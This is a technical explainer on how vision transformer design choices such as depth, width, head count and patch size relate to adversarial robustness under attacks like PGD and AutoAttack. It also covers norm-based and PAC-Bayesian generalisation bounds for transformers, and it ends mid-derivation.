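# How the design parameters of vision transformers affect adversarial robustness

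## What is being varied, and how is robustness measured?

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and processing them much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its standard form. Like other image classifiers, vision transformers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer.

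Anyone building a vision transformer must choose several numbers before training: the number of layers, the length of the internal vectors, the number of attention heads, the size of the feed-forward layer and the size of the square patches the image is divided into. Engineers want to know whether these choices make the network easier or harder to fool. Theorists also care because some generalisation bounds (proven limits on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data) depend on the same numbers.

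The meaning of a robustness result depends on whether the model was trained on attacked images, because such a model behaves very differently from one trained only on ordinary images. It also depends on whether the result measures accuracy under attack on new images or the drop in that accuracy from training images to new ones, which is all that the bounds limit.

### One image through the network

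The model ViT-B/16 divides a colour photograph 224 pixels square into a grid of square patches. The 16 is the patch size, the side of each patch in pixels, so the grid is 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector called a token. The token count N is therefore 196, and the length of each token, D, is the width of the model. In ViT-B the width also happens to be 768; smaller models compress the patch at this step and larger ones expand it.

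The network then adds a learned position vector to each token, because the later layers would otherwise treat the tokens as an unordered set. It also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front, so 197 vectors of length 768 enter the first block.

A block has two parts. The first, self-attention, moves information between tokens, and it does so in several parallel operations called heads. A head multiplies every token by three learned matrices of size D × d_h and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for that pair. Softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, converts each token's 197 scores into weights. The head's output for the token is the weighted average of all the values:

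head(z) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_h) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d_h is the head dimension. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and dividing by √d_h offsets that. ViT-B has a head count H of 12 and a head dimension of 64. The block concatenates the 12 head outputs, which gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token again, and multiplies them by another learned matrix.

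In the trained models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues inspected, some attention heads in the lowest blocks already drew on most of the image, while others drew mainly on patches close to the one being processed. The average attention distance increased with depth.

The second part of the block is the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector from D to 4D numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function (GELU) and shrinks the result back to D. The factor of 4 is the MLP ratio.

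Both parts sit inside residual connections, which means that the block adds their output to what came in and does not replace it. Before each part, layer normalisation (LN) brings the numbers in every token to a common scale. Written out, with MSA for the multi-head attention:

z′ = z + MSA(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

The depth L is the number of such blocks in a row, 12 in ViT-B. After the last block, the network normalises once more, discards every token except the class token, and applies a final matrix that gives one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that this forces the attention layers to carry information from the patches to the class token, because only that token is used for the output.

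### Parameter counts and the standard sizes

Almost all of the weights are in the blocks. The query, key and value matrices of one head have 3 × D × d_h weights, so H heads have 3D² under the usual convention d_h = D/H. The attention output matrix adds D². The feed-forward layer has one D × 4D matrix and one 4D × D matrix, which add 8D². A block therefore has 12D² weights, and a network of L blocks has about 12LD². For an MLP ratio r other than 4, the network has about (4 + 2r)LD² weights.

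Dosovitskiy and colleagues specified the Base, Large and Huge models. Touvron and colleagues added two smaller ones, DeiT-S and DeiT-Ti, which later work often calls ViT-S and ViT-Ti. The formula comes close to the published count for all five:

| Model | L | D | H | d_h | 12LD² | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | 12 | 192 | 3 | 64 | 5.3M | 5M |
| ViT-S | 12 | 384 | 6 | 64 | 21.2M | 22M |
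| ViT-B | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 84.9M | 86M |
| ViT-L | 24 | 1024 | 16 | 64 | 302.0M | 307M |
| ViT-H | 32 | 1280 | 16 | 80 | 629.1M | 632M |

The remaining parameters are the patch matrix, the position vectors, the final classifier, and the biases and normalisation constants. Including them brings the total to 86.86 million for ViT-B/16 and 304.72 million for ViT-L/16, for images of 384 pixels and 1,000 classes. These totals match those on the *vision transformer* page of the documentation for MMPretrain, an open-source model library.

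The formula does not include the number of heads or the patch size. Dividing the same width among more heads does not change the number of weights, which is the reason for the convention d_h = D/H. Patch size barely changes the count. According to MMPretrain, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches increases ViT-B from 86.86 to 88.30 million parameters, while the operations per image fall from 33.03 to 8.56 billion. "Larger model", in the sense of more parameters, therefore refers only to changes in depth, width and MLP ratio.

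The table also shows a confound that affects most of the evidence on design and robustness. ViT-Ti, ViT-S and ViT-B all have 12 blocks and a head dimension of 64; Touvron and colleagues state that only the embedding dimension and the number of heads vary. From Ti to B, both quadruple and the parameter count grows sixteenfold. If ViT-B resists an attack better than ViT-Ti, the comparison cannot show whether the cause is the width, the head count or the number of weights. The confound is worse from B to L because depth also doubles, while width grows by a third and the heads increase from 12 to 16. From L to H, the head count stays the same, but depth and width increase again and the head dimension rises to 80.

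Some of these parameters have to change together. As long as D = H × d_h, changing the width D also means changing the head count H or the head dimension d_h. An experimenter could drop this convention, since the attention output matrix can map a vector of any length back to D, but the standard models keep it. Depth can change with everything else fixed, but no two models in the standard family differ only in depth.

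Papers also use the same name for different models. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested a model named ViT-S/16 that has 8 blocks, 49 million parameters and the same hidden size as their ViT-B/16. It is a shallower ViT-B, unlike the ViT-S in the table, which has 12 blocks and 22 million parameters. Its MLP ratio may also be smaller. Eight blocks of width 768 would hold about 57 million weights with an MLP ratio of 4 and 47 million with a ratio of 3, which is close to the published figure once the embeddings and classifier are added. Comparing "S" with "B" in that paper therefore mainly shows the effect of depth, whereas in most other papers it shows the effect of width and the number of heads.

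### Attacks and budgets

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. For an image x that the network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is a valid image x′ that the network puts in another class and whose distance from x is at most ε, the attacker's perturbation budget.

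The distance depends on the norm. The most common choice, the l-infinity norm, allows every colour value of every pixel to change by up to ε. The l2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. A robust accuracy means little without both the norm and the budget. On 224-pixel images, an l-infinity budget of 4/255 allows changes with an l2 length of up to about 6.1, while *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark of models fine-tuned for robustness, sets its l2 budget at 2. Its l-infinity budget is 4/255. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) uses the same l-infinity budget on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the small 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, these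 two budgets are 4 and 8 steps of brightness.

To find a harmful change, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly the dot product of δ and that gradient. Under an l-infinity budget, the best δ moves every colour value by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

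Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the step with a smaller size α and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss))

where Π is the operation that pulls it back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

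PGD can still fail, and then the model looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced the failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the model assigns nearly all probability to the right class. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to exactly zero, so that PGD has no direction to step in. Models of different sizes may well differ in how confident they are, so this weakness can distort comparisons between them.

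Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks: a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the same attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the model's output scores, an attack that searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's prediction, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four, so the result is a worst-case accuracy over the set. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

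The choice of attack can change which size of model appears more robust. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a medium and a large version of XCiT, a vision transformer with a modified form of attention. The large model was more accurate under ten steps of PGD (52.22 against 51.50 per cent) but less accurate under the first component of AutoAttack (46.14 against 47.58 per cent).

### Why normally trained models need a gentler test

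Normal training teaches a model to classify the training images correctly but doesn't directly constrain its output on images that differ slightly from them. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. Even if the loss is only slightly sensitive to each value, an attacker can shift all of them in the direction that increases the loss, and the small effects add up.

In 2021, Shao and colleagues found that the accuracy of three plain vision transformers fell quickly as the attack budget grew. The models classified between 75.7 and 79.2 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. Under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 0.001, on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was between 39.8 and 48.1 per cent. It fell to between 5.4 and 8.5 per cent at 0.003, between 0.5 and 1.0 per cent at 0.005, and zero at 0.01. The standard budget of 4/255, about 0.016, is larger than any of these.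 The 2025 benchmark *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses that standard budget, and tests every model after adversarial fine-tuning.

At the standard budget, all normally trained models score about zero, so researchers who want to rank them have to use tiny budgets or weak attacks such as FGSM. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so rounding the attacked image to an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the attack. When accuracies are close to zero, rankings also depend on very few images. Shao and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images per model, so a robust accuracy of 0.5 per cent means the model classified only five correctly. At 0.001 the models' scores are further apart, but with 1,000 images each score still has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The size of a model's lead also depends on the attack. At a budget of 0.003, Shao and colleagues' 8-block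 model beat ViT-B by ten points under PGD but by only 0.6 points under AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the attack into the objective. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack: it looks for the worst change within the budget. The outer minimum is the training: it looks for weights that keep even that worst loss low. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images the procedure runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if these were the data. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, says that this update does reduce the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the inner search finds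 the true maximum. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, though Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily all the same.

A common variant, TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images.

With ten attack steps in the inner search, as in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, robust fine-tuning takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. Large runs often use only one or two steps, and the effect of that choice can depend on model size. Debenedetti and colleagues first trained their large XCiT model with one-step attacks, and it reached 43.78 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. When they retrained it with two steps, it reached 47.60 per cent, above the medium model's 45.24.

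Other training choices matter at least as much. In the same work, the small XCiT improved from 28.70 to 41.78 per cent on ImageNet with no change to any design parameter. The gain came from phasing the attack in gradually, removing the heavy image augmentation that vision transformers usually train with, and raising the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The standard ViT-S gained less, going from 32.70 to 37.90 per cent. A gap of five or ten points between models from two different papers may therefore have nothing to do with their depth or width.

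### Training error plus gap

Attack the training images of a finished model and count the share it gets wrong: that is its robust training error. Do the same with new images and the result is its robust test error. The difference between the two is the robust generalisation gap, so by definition

robust test error = robust training error + robust generalisation gap

The gap between training and test accuracy can account for by far the larger part of a model's error under attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that an adversarially trained convolutional network fit the CIFAR-10 training set fully, even under attack. On the test set, its accuracy under attack was 47 per cent, about 50 points lower, although it classified about 87 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the same kind of training reached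 around 90 per cent accuracy under attack, with only a small gap. In 2022, Debenedetti and colleagues still named closing this gap as a key challenge for adversarial training.

Design parameters can push the two terms in opposite directions. Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss on the training data fell as they enlarged their convolutional networks, and that very small networks under a strong attack learned nothing and gave every image the same label. More capacity lowers the first term, then. It may also raise the second, because a more flexible model can fit peculiarities of the training set that new images do not share. The sum can go either way, as some invented numbers show (all in per cent, under one fixed attack):

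| Invented model | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust training error | Gap | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, adversarially trained | 50 | 42 | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Large, adversarially trained | 75 | 48 | 25 | 27 | 52 |
| Large, normally trained | 1 | 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

The large adversarially trained model is six points more accurate than the small one, even though its gap is more than three times as large. A theorem that allows larger models a larger gap would hold here, but choosing the small model on that basis would reduce accuracy. The normally trained model has the smallest gap because it fails under attack on its training images as well as its test images.

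The reverse also occurs, at least on clean images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT-L did worse than ViT-B after pre-training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and that the larger models showed their full benefit only with about 300 million. Whether extra capacity helps depends on whether there is enough data to keep the gap small.

Checking a bound against an experiment therefore requires robust accuracy on both the training set and the test set. Debenedetti and colleagues describe clean accuracy and robust accuracy as the usual measures in adversarial training, but when a paper reports them only for test images, the gap between training and test robust accuracy remains unknown. This gap also depends on when training stops, since robustness on new images can start to decline while robustness on the training images keeps rising. To guard against this "robust overfitting", Debenedetti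 and colleagues kept the version of each model that performed best under FGSM during training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses "robust generalization" to mean robustness to kinds of perturbation not used in training, which is separate from the difference between training and test images.

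## What do generalisation bounds say about transformers on clean inputs?

The more functions a network can represent, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training images by chance. Generalisation bounds therefore include a measure of how rich the whole set of functions is, and this measure depends on depth, width and the other design parameters. The bounds in this section hold even for adversarially trained weights, but they limit only the gap between training and test loss on unaltered images. Bounds for attacked images have additional terms.

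### Fitting random labels

The usual measure of richness is Rademacher complexity. Take n training images, toss a fair coin for each one to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and see how closely the best function in the class F can match the tosses:

Rad(F) = average over tosses of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Suppose we have two images and every function outputs +1 or −1. A class with a single function scores 0 on average, since it matches each toss half the time. A class with two functions, "always +1" and "always −1", scores 1 when the two tosses agree and 0 when they differ, so its complexity is 0.5. A class with all four possible labellings always scores 1. With 100 images, the two constant functions score only about 0.08 on average, and this keeps falling as 1/√n as the number of images n grows, while a class that can fit every labelling scores 1 for any number of images.

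Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give the standard bound in this form. If the loss never exceeds c, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

gap ≤ 2 Rad + 4c √(2 log(4/δ) / n)

where Rad is the complexity of the class after the loss has been applied to its outputs. The last term does not depend on the architecture. For c = 1 and δ = 0.01 it is about 0.06 with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 0.012 with ImageNet's 1.3 million. Any effect of the design parameters must come through the first term.

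The transformer bounds below are for a network with a single output score. For a classifier with K classes and cross-entropy loss, Trauger and Tewari's argument gives a complexity about √K times larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this factor is about 32 regardless of the transformer's design.

### Covering numbers

A network with adjustable weights represents infinitely many functions, so nobody can compute the maximum by going through them. Theorists replace the class with a finite list. The covering number at resolution ε is the length of the shortest list such that every function in the class stays within ε of some listed function on all the training inputs. A result by Dudley then limits the complexity by a constant times

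a + ∫ √(log cover(ε) / n) dε

where the integral runs from a upwards and a can be any positive number.

The simplest way to build a list is to put a grid on the weights. If p weights each lie between −B and B, the grid has about (B/ε)^p points, so the log covering number is about p · log(B/ε). This method, called parameter counting, gives loose bounds for large networks. ViT-B has p = 85 million weights in its blocks, so with n = 1.3 million images, √(p/n) is already about 8. If the loss cannot exceed 1, a bound this large is vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing.

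Norm-based bounds use the size of the weights in place of their number. Suppose the absolute values of the entries of a D × D matrix add up to at most B. The matrix is then a weighted average of very simple matrices, each of which is either zero or has one non-zero entry, equal to B or −B. Draw t of these at random in proportion to their weights and average them. The result misses the original by about B/√t, so t = B²/ε² draws are enough for accuracy ε on inputs of length 1. There are 2D² + 1 simple matrices to draw from, and therefore at most (2D² + 1)^t possible averages:

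log cover(ε) ≤ (B²/ε²) · log(2D² + 1)

The number of weights now appears inside the logarithm, and their size appears outside it. With this cover, the integrand in Dudley's formula is proportional to 1/ε. Its integral is a logarithm, so the final bound shrinks as (log n)/√n.

### From log N to no dependence on N

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, set up the simplified transformer that the later papers also use. One layer with one head computes

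σ( softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ) X W_v ) W_c

X holds the N tokens as rows, W_QK is the product of the query and key matrices, W_v and W_c are the value and output matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function. The model sums the outputs of several heads and, between layers, shrinks any token vector longer than 1 to length 1. A final vector w turns the class token into a score. Unlike a real vision transformer, the model merges attention and the feed-forward layer into one step and leaves out the residual connections.

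For one layer whose weight norms are at most C, Edelman and colleagues bound the gap by the order of √(poly(C) · log N / n), where poly(C) is a polynomial in C. The dependence on N is weak because of softmax. If no attention score changes by more than ε, a token's attention weights change by at most 2ε in total, however many tokens there are, so small errors in W_QK do not add up across tokens. The logarithm remains because the cover has to match the network on every token of every training image, or n × N points, and the size of the cover for linear maps grows with the logarithm of that number. That cover assumes a limit on the (2,1) norm, which is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's columns.

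In the first version, *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021), the log covering number grew as the square of the width D, which puts a factor of D in the gap. The published one-layer result has no such factor. The first version's log covering number also grew exponentially with depth and, for H equal heads, as H³, which puts a factor of H^1.5 in the gap. If training adjusts the position vectors, as it does in vision transformers, the dependence on N could become linear.

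Trauger and Tewari removed N altogether. A linear map is fixed by what it does to the D basis vectors. If two matrices nearly agree on those, they nearly agree on every token of limited size, because each token is a combination of basis vectors. One list of matrices therefore serves any number of tokens. Their one-layer bound has the leading term

B_w B_c B_v L_σ · B_x³ · B_QK · √(log(2D² + 1)) · (log n)/√n

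Here B_x is an upper bound on the length of a token vector, and L_σ is the steepest slope of σ. The other factors bound the weights, and B_QK bounds the sum of the absolute values of the entries of W_QK (its (1,1) norm). When the outputs of H heads are summed, the bound grows by a factor of H, because the complexity of a sum is at most the sum of the complexities.

For several layers they reworked the multi-layer proof from Edelman and colleagues. An error in one layer passes through all the layers above it, and each can magnify it by up to

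ρ = L_σ ‖W_c‖ ‖W_v‖ (1 + 4‖W_QK‖)

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value, the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound therefore contains a product of L − 1 such factors. How large these factors are in real attention layers is a question about sensitivity, which a later section takes up. Extending the multi-layer method to many heads gives H^1.5, as in the older result, although the one-layer argument needs only H.

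*On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers* (Truong, 2024) considers a single layer again and removes the log n factor from the bound. The norm-based cover has a small log-size at coarse resolutions, but this grows as 1/ε² at fine ones. The grid cover's log-size grows only as log(1/ε), so it is smaller at fine resolutions. Using the smaller cover at each ε keeps the integral finite down to ε = 0, so the bound shrinks as 1/√n.

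Truong also accounts for the rank r of each matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output. A D × D matrix of rank r has r(2D − r) free numbers, and his grid cover grows with that count. W_QK is the product of a D × d_h and a d_h × D matrix, so its rank is at most d_h, and the head dimension therefore plays a role in this bound that it lacks in the others. In ViT-B, d_h is 64 and D is 768, which reduces the count for one head from about 590,000 to 94,000.

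### The 1/n rate

The newest result promises much faster convergence. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, use offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty from the score of each function:

average over tosses of [ max over g of (1/n) Σ ( σᵢ g(xᵢ) − β g(xᵢ)² ) ]

Here g is a function's extra loss compared with the best function available. A function far from the best one has large values of g and therefore a large penalty, so it can no longer reach the maximum by matching coin tosses. For a finite list of M functions, the ordinary complexity is of order √(log M / n) and the offset version is of order (log M)/n. The main assumptions are that all norms and inputs are bounded and that the change in loss is at most proportional to the change in output. Further theorems relax the bound on inputs, but pixel values are bounded anyway.

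This bound applies to the excess risk, which is the trained network's expected test loss minus the lowest possible test loss, and not to the gap between training and test loss. No general bound on that gap could shrink as 1/n, because the average loss of even one fixed function on n random images fluctuates by order 1/√n.

The norm-based theorem also appears to contain a mistake. Trauger and Tewari derive an expression (γ + η)³/ε² for the *logarithm* of the multi-layer covering number, where γ and η collect the norms. Li and colleagues use this expression in their bound but take a second logarithm. The extra logarithm turns exponential growth with depth into linear growth, and it is also needed for the 1/n rate. Without the extra logarithm, the bound is of order (γ + η)³/(nε²) + ε. The best choice of ε then gives a rate of n^(−1/3), which is slower than the 1/√n of the older bounds.

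Their second theorem uses ranks and relies on a lemma from an earlier version of Truong's paper, in which the log covering number grows with r alone. This cannot hold at fine resolutions, because a map with a single output has rank 1 but still has D free weights, so a fine grid needs about (1/ε)^D points. The current version of Truong's paper has the factor r × D. With that factor, the 1/n rate still holds up to logarithms, but the result is again a form of parameter counting and would be vacuous for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet.

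The table shows how each bound depends on the design parameters when every norm stays fixed. Rows marked "Corrected" include the two repairs just described.

| Bound | Limits | Depth L | Width D | Heads H | Tokens N | Images n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | gap | exponential | √log D (first version: D) | H^1.5 | √log N | 1/√n, up to logs |
| Trauger and Tewari, one layer | gap | – | √log D | H | none | (log n)/√n |
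| Trauger and Tewari, L layers | gap | ρ^(L−1) if ρ > 1 | √log D | H^1.5 | none | (log n)/√n |
| Truong, one layer | gap | – | in the log cover: log(rD) at coarse ε, rD at fine ε | one head | none | 1/√n |
| Li and colleagues, one layer, norms, as printed | excess risk | – | inside a constant | H, up to logs | none | 1/n |
| Li and colleagues, L layers, norms, as printed | excess risk | L | inside a constant | one head | none | 1/n |
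| Li and colleagues, L layers, norms, corrected | excess risk | exponential if ρ > 1 | (log D)^(1/3) | one head | none | n^(−1/3) |
| Li and colleagues, L layers, ranks, corrected | excess risk | between L and L² | rD | one head | none | (log n)/n |

### Doubling one parameter with the norms fixed

The generalisation gap need not rise and fall with the norm-based bounds, because a bound only limits how large the gap can be, and it can double without the gap growing.

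Doubling the token count should then have almost no effect. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, going from 196 to 392 tokens raises the bound of Edelman and colleagues by a little over 1 per cent and leaves Trauger and Tewari's unchanged. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 raises the factor √log(2D² + 1) by about 5 per cent. The feed-forward layer's hidden size also appears only inside a logarithm, if at all, so the MLP ratio should have a similarly small effect.

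Doubling the number of heads doubles the one-layer bound and multiplies the multi-layer one by 2.8.

The effect of depth on the bound depends on ρ. If ρ is below 1, errors shrink as they pass through the layers, and extra layers soon stop adding to the bound. At ρ = 1, the bound grows roughly as L^1.5, so going from 12 to 24 layers multiplies it by about 2.8. The same change multiplies it by over a hundred at ρ = 1.5 and by about 4,000 at ρ = 2. On this reading, a designer who wants a small generalisation gap can add width and tokens freely, but should add heads with some care and worry mainly about depth.

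### Why the norms do not stay fixed

That advice depends on the assumption about the norms, which is implausible for width. A D × D matrix of independent random numbers of typical size 1/√D keeps its outputs on about the same scale as its inputs, and its largest singular value is about 2 for any large D. Its (1,1) norm, however, is about 0.8 · D^1.5, or 17,000 for D = 768. When the width doubles, this norm grows by a factor of 2.8 and the (2,1) norm doubles. If W_QK behaved like this, doubling the width would nearly triple the one-layer complexity, whereas the explicit formula gives an increase of 5 per cent. Trained matrices are not random, and a matrix with few large entries has a much smaller (1,1) norm, so the true growth needs to be measured.

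In the theory, each added head has the same limit on its weight norms as the existing heads. In a standard vision transformer, however, doubling the number of heads at fixed width halves the size of each head. Each value matrix then has half as many entries and usually a smaller norm, which can cancel some or all of the factor H. The predicted harm from extra heads therefore applies to adding heads of the same size, not to dividing a fixed width among more heads.

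Some experiments have tested how the number of tokens affects generalisation. Edelman and colleagues trained a transformer layer to recognise when three particular bits in a long random string were all 1, and the number of examples needed to avoid overfitting grew in line with log N. Trauger and Tewari trained a one-layer model with D = 64 and two heads to find the majority bit among nine fixed positions in strings of 20 to 200 bits, using 300 training strings and five runs for each length. Neither the sum of absolute weights nor the generalisation gap showed any trend with length.

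Both tasks keep the number of relevant tokens constant while the string grows, which is the case where the norms are least likely to increase. Edelman and colleagues prove that a layer can represent any yes-or-no function of s bits in the string with norms of 2^O(s), and that norms polynomial in s are enough if the order of those bits does not matter. In a photograph, by contrast, smaller patches cut an object into more pieces, so s probably rises with N, and the norms may rise too.

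Training also changes the norms. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up its scores, for example through larger weights. Weight decay counteracts this growth, but two models trained with the same weight decay need not end up with the same norms. Small differences matter in a deep network. With 12 layers, raising ρ from 1.0 to 1.1 in every layer roughly triples the product of the factors. Two models designed to differ only in depth can therefore have very different bounds because their norms also differ, so a test of the predicted effect of depth has to measure the weight matrices too.

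## How do the bounds change when inputs are attacked?

To bound the gap in robustness, theorists keep the coin-toss measure of richness and change the functions it measures. For each setting of the weights, they replace the loss on an image with the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

worst-case loss(x, y) = max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)

The adversarial function class is the set of all these worst-case losses, and its Rademacher complexity is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) note in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that the general theorem applies directly once this complexity replaces the clean one. Here the theorem assumes an attacker who always finds the true maximum loss, which PGD and AutoAttack only approximate.

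Bounding the new complexity is harder because the attacked image depends on the weights. In a proof without attacks, the training images stay fixed, so the finite list of functions only has to approximate each matrix's output on fixed inputs. Under attack, replacing a matrix with a similar one from the list also changes which image the attacker picks. In a deep network, the attacked image depends on every layer, so the input to layer 3 depends on the weights of layer 10, and a proof that works upwards one layer at a time fails.

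### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the maximum has a simple formula. The classifier gives the score ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of each input value times its weight, and is right when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive, where y is +1 or −1. Under an l-infinity budget, the best attack is an FGSM step, which costs ε|wᵢ| per input value:

min over allowed δ of y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the Rademacher complexity, each image's value is multiplied by its coin toss σᵢ, and the sum splits into two parts:

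(1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ · (1/n) Σ σᵢ

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the two maxima. The first part gives the clean complexity, since a fair toss times a fixed label is still a fair toss. In the second part, the average of n tosses is typically about 1/√n in size. If the p-norm of w is at most Θ, then ‖w‖₁ is at most Θd^(1−1/p), where d is the number of input values. A vector reaches this limit when all its weights have the same size. Therefore

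adversarial complexity ≤ clean complexity + εΘd^(1−1/p)/√n

Yin and colleagues also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as both the clean complexity and a constant times the extra term. They write one intermediate inequality in the proof as an equality, but both results hold without that step.

CIFAR-10 has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 and n = 50,000, and the usual attack budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. For p = 2, the extra term is 0.0314 × 55.4 × Θ / 223.6, or about 0.0078Θ. For p = 1, the factor √d = 55.4 disappears and the term is about 0.00014Θ.

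Θ limits the 1-norm in one formula and the 2-norm in the other, so a limit on the 1-norm is not 55 times better. For example, a vector with 3,072 equal weights and a 2-norm of 1 has a 1-norm of 55.4, and both formulas give a bound of 0.0078. The 1-norm formula gives a smaller bound only when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

The extra term is also small, at roughly 6 per cent of the clean one. This assumes that a typical colour value is about half the full scale, which gives a CIFAR-10 image an l2 length of about 28 and a clean complexity of about 0.12Θ for p = 2. A higher resolution would not change the percentage, because the lengths of the image and the largest perturbation both grow as √d.

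Yin and colleagues tested the effect of input dimension using MNIST digits with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. The robust generalisation gap of a linear classifier grew with the number of pixels. But each time they split each pixel into four, they halved the pixel values to keep the l2 length of every image the same. This makes a fixed ε a larger fraction of each pixel value, so the test confirms the formula but does not show that higher-resolution photographs are harder to defend.

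They also penalized the sum of absolute weights during adversarial training. The gap shrank as the penalty grew, both for linear classifiers trained on 1,000 digits and for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. A smaller gap alone does not mean higher robust test accuracy.

### Early attempts at deep networks

Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on adversarial complexity for networks with ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero. If the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values is at most r, the complexity is at least a constant times r(B + ε√d)/√n, where B is the typical l2 length of a training image. So a proof that restricts only the singular values cannot remove the √d. In a vision transformer, image resolution determines d, so this term does not depend on depth, width or patch size.

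Upper bounds took longer to prove. One approach replaces the worst-case loss with a surrogate, a simpler loss that contains no maximum. Yin and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, and their bound does not depend explicitly on d when the absolute values of the first matrix's entries have a limited sum. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, add a penalty on the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. The network can train directly on their surrogate, but the surrogate bounds only a first-order approximation of the worst-case loss, so a larger attack can do more damage than the approximation predicts.

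Other proofs kept the true loss, but their bounds are larger. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares two of them. One uses a cover of the weights, which does not depend on the images and adds a factor that grows with the width. The other uses a cover of all possible perturbations, which adds a factor of at least √(Ld), up to constants, where L is the number of layers and d is the input dimension. For 12 layers and 224-pixel images, √(Ld) is about 1,300.

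### The PAC-Bayesian bound of 2023

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed these factors with a short argument about margins. The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class, so an attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative. Take two networks with margins g and g′, and let a and b be the images within the budget where each margin is smallest. Because a is the worst image for g, g(a) ≤ g(b), and so

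g(a) − g′(b) ≤ g(b) − g′(b)

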